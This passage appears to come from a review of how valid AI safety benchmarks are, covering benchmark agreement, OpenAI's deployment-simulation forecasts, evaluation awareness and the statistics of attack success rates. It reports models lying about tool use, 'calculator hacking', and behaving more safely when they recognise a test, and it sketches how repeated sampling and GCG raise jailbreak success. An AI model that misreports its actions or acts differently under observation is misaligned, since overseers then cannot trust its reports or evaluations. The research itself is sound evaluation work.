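Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 models that completed AgentHarm. Among all 12, it was the least safe on ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. To summarise the agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which extends rank correlation to several rankings at once. If k benchmarks rank n models, and S is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, then

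W = 12S / (k²(n³ − n)).

Kendall's W measures agreement among rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and averages 1/k when k rankings are unrelated, which is 0.25 for four benchmarks. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so agreement among the benchmarks' rankings was no better than chance.

InjecAgent adds almost nothing to this calculation because ten of the 11 models never fell for its attacks and the other did so once in 50 cases. So many ties also make W sensitive to how they are handled. With tied models given their average rank, the rounded scores that Li and colleagues published give a W of 0.15, or 0.19 after the usual correction for ties. Leaving InjecAgent out also gives 0.19, compared with a chance value of 0.33 for three benchmarks. The conclusion holds in each case, but the exact value of W means little.

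Three of the four benchmarks also test different risks, so there was little reason to expect them to agree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent, however, both test resistance to planted instructions. Three leading models fell for every attack on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the 1.00 scores on AgentDojo show real vulnerability because it ranked models similarly in four of its simulated workplaces. But a fault in the set-up those workplaces share would also produce similar results in all four. Someone would have to read the transcripts to tell which explanation is right.

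The audit by Wang and colleagues covered R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few for a comparison with InjecAgent. The other three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models very differently. In these four examples, higher is safer, and R-Judge specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless:

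| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

The smallest Llama model had the safest AgentHarm score of all 18 models. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safer than one that succeeds. InjecAgent has a related problem with this model. Only 116 of its 300 outputs were usable, so its score could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74 depending on how one counts the rest.

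R-Judge has a different flaw, since its F1 metric rewards a program that always answers "unsafe". That program scored 0.690, beating five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. F1 gives no direct credit for specificity, the share of safe records correctly labelled safe. The model with the highest specificity, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.702, barely above the program's. Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability also depends on the metric. F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while specificity correlated at only 0.16.

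### What a small panel can show

Two correlations in Wang and colleagues' early results mostly disappeared as they added models. Across seven models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64, so models that judged records fairly seemed more willing to do harm. Across 18 models, it was +0.02. The correlation between specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

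Chance alone could produce the early result. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Unrelated rankings of seven models would produce correlations that large about as often. When two rankings are unrelated, rho has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes roughly 30 models, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85.

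These figures assume that the models are independent, which they seldom are. Desai and colleagues' 53 models come from 31 families, and versions from one family often behave alike. If every family behaved as a single model, the standard error would be 0.18 instead of 0.14. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families to calculate intervals for the correlations. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, the correlation of +0.02 ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when one company's models were left out at a time. The larger panel removes the evidence for a trade-off but doesn't establish that the two benchmarks are unrelated.

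The choice of models can matter as much as their number. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between capability and jailbreak resistance, meaning more capable models resisted somewhat less well. Wang and colleagues, using different jailbreaks and newer models, found correlations of +0.08 for 21 models and +0.34 for 41. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work in which agreement between benchmarks also depended on whether researchers compared the whole ranking or only the top of it. Someone choosing among the five best models learns little from a correlation that mostly reflects the gap between those five and much weaker ones.

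### Faulty measurement or several kinds of safety?

Weak agreement can mean that some benchmarks measure their concept badly, or that "safety" covers properties that don't go together. Random error is the easiest explanation to test. If two benchmarks measured exactly the same thing, apart from random error due to the choice of items, their expected correlation would be

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second),

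where reliability is the agreement between two halves of the same test, adjusted to its full length. Wang and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.96 or more for the three benchmarks that most models completed. Two perfect measures of the same property would then correlate at about 0.96, so noise from the choice of items can't explain values near zero. The calculation doesn't cover differences between repeated runs, because they ran each model once. It also can't detect a consistent fault, such as AgentHarm's credit for failed attempts, because both halves of the test have it.

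Some of the disagreement clearly comes from faults like this one. BBQ accuracy and R-Judge's F1 reward things other than what their names suggest, and better scoring would fix much of the disagreement they cause. But tests that seem sound also disagree. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* needed three factors to describe its eight benchmarks, since one factor explained only 47% of the variation and three explained 77%. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer defined a factor that was almost unrelated to strictness. AdvBench belonged to a third factor, separate from HarmBench's, although both benchmarks consist of harmful requests. However, a factor based on only two benchmarks is fragile, and a different pair might have given a different result.

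Even a single benchmark may measure several properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analysed HarmBench answers from the models on the HELM Safety ranking and rejected a single "harmful refusal" dimension. Separate dimensions for standard requests, requests with added context and copyright requests fit the data well. These dimensions were related but not interchangeable. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. One dimension was more than seven times as strong as the next, which the paper interprets as a common mechanism for refusing all kinds of harm. The evidence from a second set, XSafety, was borderline.

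Both findings can be true. Prompts within one benchmark usually share a style, format and judge, and any of these could make the answers look one-dimensional. HarmBench is less uniform because its copyright requests need a different kind of judgement from the rest. A multitrait-multimethod design, which tests several harms with several methods on the same models, would separate the effects of the method from those of the harm. None of these studies did this in full, because they all analysed existing benchmarks.

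The best evidence that safety benchmarks can agree comes from two with closely matched aims. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a jailbreak test that also scores compliance with harmful requests. Across 19 models, the correlation between them was 0.72 after adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both benchmarks used judges from OpenAI, which may have raised the correlation. Still, 0.72 is far higher than the correlations between benchmarks with different aims.

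For some behaviours there may be no stable property to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* measured how often six models manipulated others in six environments built on one framework. The model rankings from different environments had an average correlation of only 0.055, and the paper concludes that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Six models is a very small sample, but the shared framework makes differences in method a less likely cause of the low correlation. If this conclusion holds, a model's manipulation score in one setting does little to predict its behaviour in another.

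Desai and colleagues point out that the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, adds up five signs that need not go together, so low correlations between them are no reason to discard it. A safety score could work the same way, as a list of separate requirements. Its designers would then have to justify each item and its weight by the harm it represents, since agreement between the items would no longer count as evidence that the total is valid.

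## Do benchmark scores predict behaviour after release?

Two benchmarks can agree closely and both be wrong about how a model behaves once people use it. The most direct check is to test predictive validity by comparing a score recorded before release with the model's measured behaviour afterwards. Researchers rarely do this for safety benchmarks. In the most thorough attempt so far, OpenAI forecast the behaviour of its own models.

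### Why the check is rare

Checking whether benchmark scores predict behaviour after release requires records of what users asked a released model and how it replied. Developers hold those records and seldom share them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, lists this unequal access to information among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. Yu and colleagues propose estimating behaviour after release by weighting failure rates by how common each harm is in use, but outsiders can't check the estimate without the same records.

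Most outside researchers therefore use substitutes. Wang and colleagues compared agent-safety benchmarks with other tests, which they describe as stand-ins for real-world harm. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) offers a way to compare models for uses that no labelled benchmark covers, such as a Norwegian public agency's chatbot, but states that the method doesn't prove that scores reflect real-world safety in that setting.

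Some difficulties would remain even with access to the records. Most kinds of misbehaviour are rare, so measuring them takes hundreds of thousands of conversations. Developers also tend to release only models that did well on their own tests, so the models with the worst scores have no behaviour after release to compare. Universities have the same problem when they check an entrance exam against students' grades, because they only have grades for the students they admitted.

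### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the unreliable link between a model's results before release and its usefulness or risk in practice. They cite two studies in which models made errors that their good benchmark scores did not reveal.

In one study, researchers trained language models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The benchmarks missed these errors, but the researchers found them by testing the models, so a wider set of tests could have caught the problem before release.

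The other study, which is closer to real use, found that models with strong results on medical benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in a collection of more than 300,000 real interactions. This shows that a high score doesn't rule out failures, but few benchmarks are meant to guarantee that. Predictive validity depends on whether models with higher scores fail less often, which the report's summary doesn't cover.

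### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) work at OpenAI, so for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* they could use records that outsiders lack. They took a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations and kept each conversation up to that message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For each kind already listed, a model judge with fixed instructions (a grader) labelled the replies, and the share it flagged became the forecast. After release, the same graders labelled the model's real replies.

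The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, drawn only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, API conversations and any conversation with an attached file. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about web search results. GPT-5 did all the grading.

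For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly before release, on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the final forecasts were blind, although the model was already in use. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each category's rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses Challenging Prompts, the test sets that OpenAI reports in its system cards. These contain real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, and they cover nine of the content categories.

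### Predicting the direction of change

The real rate in the nine shared categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 comparisons between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92%). Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%), about what chance would give. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

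The scores of 92% for the simulation and 54% for Challenging Prompts overstate the difference between them. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time and was marked wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Across all 13 cases, only the simulation was right in five, and only Challenging Prompts was right in none. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Even that figure assumes that the cases are independent, but the same categories recur across three releases.

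The extremism result is still a weakness of Challenging Prompts. Its extremism scores were saturated, so they couldn't predict the rise in extremist content in use, from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Predicting the rate

The simulation also forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of double the true rate counts as much as one of half. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be about 15 or 6.7.

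These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

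The correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence of predictive accuracy than it seems. Some categories are over a hundred times more common than others, so any method that gets each category's rate roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the real rates correlate at about 0.88 with the published forecasts and at about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation gets the scale of each problem about right, but assuming that the rates won't change does about as well.

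Williams and colleagues tested this more formally. If a grader flags K of N real replies, a forecast p receives the penalty

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lowest on average when p equals the true rate. The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The team had predicted before seeing the outcomes that the simulation would do better, and the result gave no support for that (p = 0.66). Because common misbehaviour affects the penalty most, three categories (inventing facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) account for nearly all of the net difference, so the average says little about the other 17.

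The simulation beat the no-change forecast mostly in categories where the rate changed a lot. It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers care most about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change, so developers can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation.

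Challenging Prompts gave poorer estimates of the rates than the simulation. The team converted its scores into rates by fitting a line through the results of three earlier models in each category. For non-violent crime, the estimate was 0.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't treat this result as confirmation because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

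### The largest miss

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it were searching. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 did it three times as often as GPT-5.2, but the simulation had predicted a large drop, so its forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been about 3 times too low.

To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, any difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as the tools available to the model. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. When OpenAI piloted the method in the GPT-5.4 system card, it warned that real conditions were difficult to reconstruct. Changes in users' requests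 mattered less, although they might matter more if a new model let people do very different things.

The same method is better at finding a new behaviour than at measuring it. In a retrospective audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release, the team found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The real rates also change when the model stays the same. In a typical category, the flagged rate varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed its system prompts during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A benchmark gives each model a single score, so it can't predict these changes.

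### What the study leaves out

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the study tests whether a simulation can predict what GPT-5 will flag. Mistakes that GPT-5 makes consistently don't count against the forecast. For example, GPT-5.4's rate for hate was 39 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 5,000, about half of those 39 would be false alarms. The forecast would contain the same false alarms and look accurate partly because of them. Williams and colleagues had checked the graders in earlier work, but a sample of real replies labelled by people outside OpenAI would be a stronger test.

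The graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. Recognising deception this way may become harder, because OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI says that the simulation method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happened once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Skilled attacks are also rare in ordinary traffic, so a random sample of conversations provides little evidence of how well a model resists them. OpenAI presents the simulation as a complement to adversarial testing, which it still considers necessary.

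The main study also does not cover agents. In a separate experiment, the team replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original session and the code, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since run GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

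The study didn't test any public benchmarks, which is its most important omission for anyone choosing between them. Challenging Prompts is OpenAI's own set, and the company warns that error rates on it don't represent average traffic. HarmBench or AIR-Bench might predict changes in real behaviour better or worse than Challenging Prompts does. Researchers could use the study's method to find out, by recording each benchmark's scores for several successive models and comparing the changes in scores with changes in behaviour in real use.

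### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can try a weaker version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing.

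Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error in the misconduct categories from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This accuracy is modest, but the method uses data that anyone can download, and an outsider could apply it to several companies' models. How well it would work for them is unknown. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, and the team checked its forecasts only against newer ChatGPT models, so the forecasts may be less accurate for other companies' users.

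### When a model recognises the test

Every test before release relies on the model behaving the same way in testing as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could undermine this. In an invented example, model A gives harmful answers 2% of the time when it takes a prompt for a test and 10% of the time otherwise. It recognises 99% of benchmark prompts as tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, so it gives harmful answers about 2.1% of the time on the benchmark and 9.6% of the time in use. Model B gives harmful answers 5% of the time in both settings. The benchmark would rank A as safer than B, even though A gives harmful answers almost twice as often in use.

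The recognition rates in this example are close to those that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts of its work to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, so the simulation avoids most of the problem. The model seemed to recognise the conventional tests by obvious features of their format.

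These figures measure what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it considers while doing a task. The conventional tests covered mathematics, coding and whether a model schemes or cheats, but included no refusal benchmark, so the rates may differ for the prompts in HarmBench or AdvBench.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Of these, testers can most easily observe whether a model says so, by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In tests of scheming and cheating, 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's transcripts contained such remarks, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

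However, if a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones better than chance (AUC above 0.7 at the best layer). But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness, and the classifier's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also found that most open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested, even in scenarios designed to tempt an agent to misbehave.

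A classifier that reads the internal signal may detect only the format of test prompts, which look different from ordinary messages. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models directly whether transcripts came from tests. The best model had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people. When the prompts varied format and purpose separately, the best result fell to 0.62, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance because they had been recognising the look of a benchmark.

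### Does recognition make models look safer?

The evidence is mixed, but some of it suggests that benchmark scores are inflated. The interpretability company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this raises their measured safety, according to Bharadwaj's summary. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in tempting scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the suppressed features included ones for fictional and suspicious content, so suppressing them may have affected more than test recognition.

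Other results don't fit the simple explanation that models behave well because they are being watched. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 HarmBench requests, in the original wording and in four other framings. Of the 140 differences from the original, 21 were statistically significant, including both increases and decreases in compliance. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Calling the request hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

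Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overstate how safe models are in use. Their framing results don't establish this, since the models were slightly more cautious when the prompt mentioned real use than when it mentioned grading. Telling a model it is being tested is also different from the model noticing on its own. The results do show that a few words of context can change a safety score by several points.

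The kind of test a model believes it is taking may matter more than whether it recognises that it is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when it suspected a test of its limits. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, if it complies only because it thinks the task is a harmless exercise.

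### What recent system cards report

Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already limited what testers are willing to conclude about the most capable models. Heidari and colleagues describe a case, which Anthropic reported in 2026, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found little misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra, but also more evaluation awareness. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

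Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. OpenAI found that as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, they reasoned more about how tasks are graded or overseen, in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. These results partly depend on how openly a model reasons, so a model that learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning would appear less aware even if its awareness had not changed.

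Replaying real conversations is the most promising remedy among these studies, but it works best for misbehaviour that is common in ordinary use. Staged tests can cover rare, high-stakes situations, such as a chance to evade the developer's control, but models recognise these tests most easily. A developer could make staged tests harder to recognise by building them from real work sessions, as OpenAI does when it simulates coding tasks. The developer would still have to decide how the model should behave in situations no real user has created yet.

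## When can two safety scores be compared?

Suppose attacks succeed against model A 40% of the time in one paper and against model B 65% of the time in another. Whether this shows that A is safer depends on how the testers measured each rate. Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. They write about attack success rates, but the argument applies to any safety score.

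### The same quantity, measured properly

A reported score estimates something nobody can observe directly, such as the probability that a certain kind of attack succeeds. Comparing two scores requires "conceptual coherence", meaning that the quantities they estimate are comparable, and "measurement validity", meaning that each score is a sound estimate of its own quantity. In the paper's medical example, a doctor learns little about which treatment is better by comparing the share of patients alive three years after the old treatment with the share alive two years after the new one. Recruiting more patients would make both estimates more precise but would not make them comparable.

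What an attack success rate measures depends on the threat model and on the rule for combining several attempts at one goal. Two scores can be comparable even if the test procedures differ. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but both sets should use the same definition of toxic speech. Using the same procedure doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable, because a benchmark no longer measures the same thing once a developer has trained a model on its prompts.

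### One attempt or 392

The paper's main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared their own jailbreak with GCG, an automated search for text that defeats a model's refusals. On Llama 2 13B, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. But their method generated 392 answers per request (eight under each of 49 settings for randomness) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, while GCG generated only one answer per request, after 500 search steps.

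If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A success rate of 1% per try becomes about 63% over 100 tries and 98% over 392. The two published figures therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better.

A reader can't repair this by putting the average score into the formula, because the result depends on how the failures are spread over the requests. In this invented example, each model answers 100 harmful requests:

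| Model | Chance of a harmful answer per try | Success rate, 1 try | Success rate, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% on every request | 1% | 63% |
| B | 100% on two requests, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% |

Model A is safer against someone who asks once but far less safe against someone who asks 100 times. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models when they reran the experiment on Llama 2. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

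They also tried repeating plain requests, taken from a study of 17 jailbreak methods. With 50 tries per request at a very high temperature, Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer to 83% of them. In the original study, the best method scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone who proposes an attack that uses many attempts should show that it beats the same number of plain repetitions.

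Papers use the label "Top-1" for two different attack success rates. Some papers count a request as broken if any of several attack templates works on it. In the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, Top-1 is the success rate of the single best template over all requests. If ten templates each broke a different tenth of the requests, the first definition would give 100% and the second 10%.

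### Prompts and judges that distort the comparison

Even when two scores estimate the same quantity, comparing them can mislead if the prompts or the judge are poor. The 17-method study used 160 prompts meant to violate companies' usage policies, and 31% to 52% of them succeeded even without a jailbreak, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it for one prompt, arguably for seven, and not for two. Several of the ten prompts only ask whether the model "can" do something. A model that scores worse on such prompts may just be more willing to answer reasonable questions.

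One model's scores for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because nobody calibrates the difficulty of the prompts between categories. A higher attack success rate for hate speech than for adult content may only mean that the designers wrote harder tests for hate speech.

A judge can bias the comparison between two models even when it is equally accurate on both, if its errors differ between them. In the paper's example, two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet it reports harmful-answer rates of 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. In a published comparison that the paper cites, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude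 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

### Noise and bias at each stage

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that random noise and systematic bias enter at every stage of a safety test, from its datasets and attack algorithms to its evaluation of the answers. More data reduces the noise but not the bias.

Most of the datasets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often test on subsets as small as 40 without fully explaining how they chose them. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The score is also biased if developers train a defence on prompts from the dataset later used to test it.

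At the attack stage, small choices in the code can change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable ways and got success rates of 71% to 85% with a system prompt and 47% without one. On Llama 2, overlooking one invisible whitespace token that the model puts at the start of its replies lowered GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%. Many attacks also search for text that makes the model begin with "Sure, here", so a model that naturally agrees in other words looks more resistant than it is.

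At the evaluation stage, one study compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models under 10 attacks. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 points for specific attacks and up to 24 points across models.

A case study shows how these problems can change a conclusion. OpenAI researchers had reported that o1 both resisted harmful requests better than leading models and refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts from a published chart and tested the difference from Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

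| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered (250) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, harmful prompts resisted (313), automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The automated judge underrated both models, but it underrated Claude more, and that difference produced o1's clear lead on harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall conclusion sound because larger internal tests supported it.

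They also give arguments against their own position. Small datasets reduce the computation needed for research, since GCG's default settings require about 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt. Fifty prompts are enough to reveal a large effect, and a carefully chosen 100 questions can approximate a model's score on the full MMLU knowledge test. Image generation improved quickly despite flawed metrics, and researchers keep inventing new attacks and defences for language models. These are good reasons to use small studies to test whether an attack works at all, but they don't justify ranking two models whose scores are a few points apart.

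Beyer and colleagues recommend more standardisation, which would remove many of the differences in code. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a fully standardised test can still mislead if the judge's errors vary by model. The two positions are compatible, because Beyer and colleagues also want people to check a sample of about 100 judged answers for each new attack or defence.

### How large a gap has to be

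Suppose two models fail on 5% and 8% of 300 prompts each. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.05 × 0.95/300 + 0.08 × 0.92/300) = 0.020,

and the 95% interval is the 3-point gap give or take 1.96 standard errors, or about 4 points. It runs from −0.9 to 6.9, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a gap of nearly 7 points. A result like this doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

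Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists. With 300 prompts per model, the power to detect a true gap between 5% and 8% is only about 32%. The number of prompts per model needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

which gives about 1,050 here. Because the gap is squared, detecting one half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

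### Pairing the results prompt by prompt

Two models that answer the same prompts tend to fail on the same difficult ones, and a test that uses this needs less data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each prompt and then the standard error of those differences. Here is one way in which the failures of 5% and 8% might overlap:

| | Model B safe | Model B unsafe |
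|---|---|---|
| **Model A safe** | 273 | 12 |
| **Model A unsafe** | 3 | 12 |

McNemar's test uses only the 15 prompts on which the models' results differed, because the other 285 don't show which model is safer. One model did better on 12 of the 15 and the other on 3. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Pairing the results by prompt also narrows the interval for the gap from 4 points either side to 2.5, and reduces the number of prompts needed for 80% power from about 1,050 to about 430. If the models had shared only one failure, each model's score would be unchanged, but the split would be 23 to 14 and the p-value about 0.19.

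Published totals can't always show whether the difference between two models' scores is statistically significant. On XSTest, o1 mishandled about 18 harmless prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 28. If Sonnet failed on all 18 of the prompts o1 did, a paired test gives a p-value of 0.002, but if their failures don't overlap, it gives about 0.18. Publishing each model's result on every prompt would let readers calculate the actual p-value.

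### Reruns and groups of prompts

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single run adds noise. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Reruns reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, collecting two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half, but no number of reruns reduces it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts therefore give a less precise score than one answer to each of 3,000 prompts.

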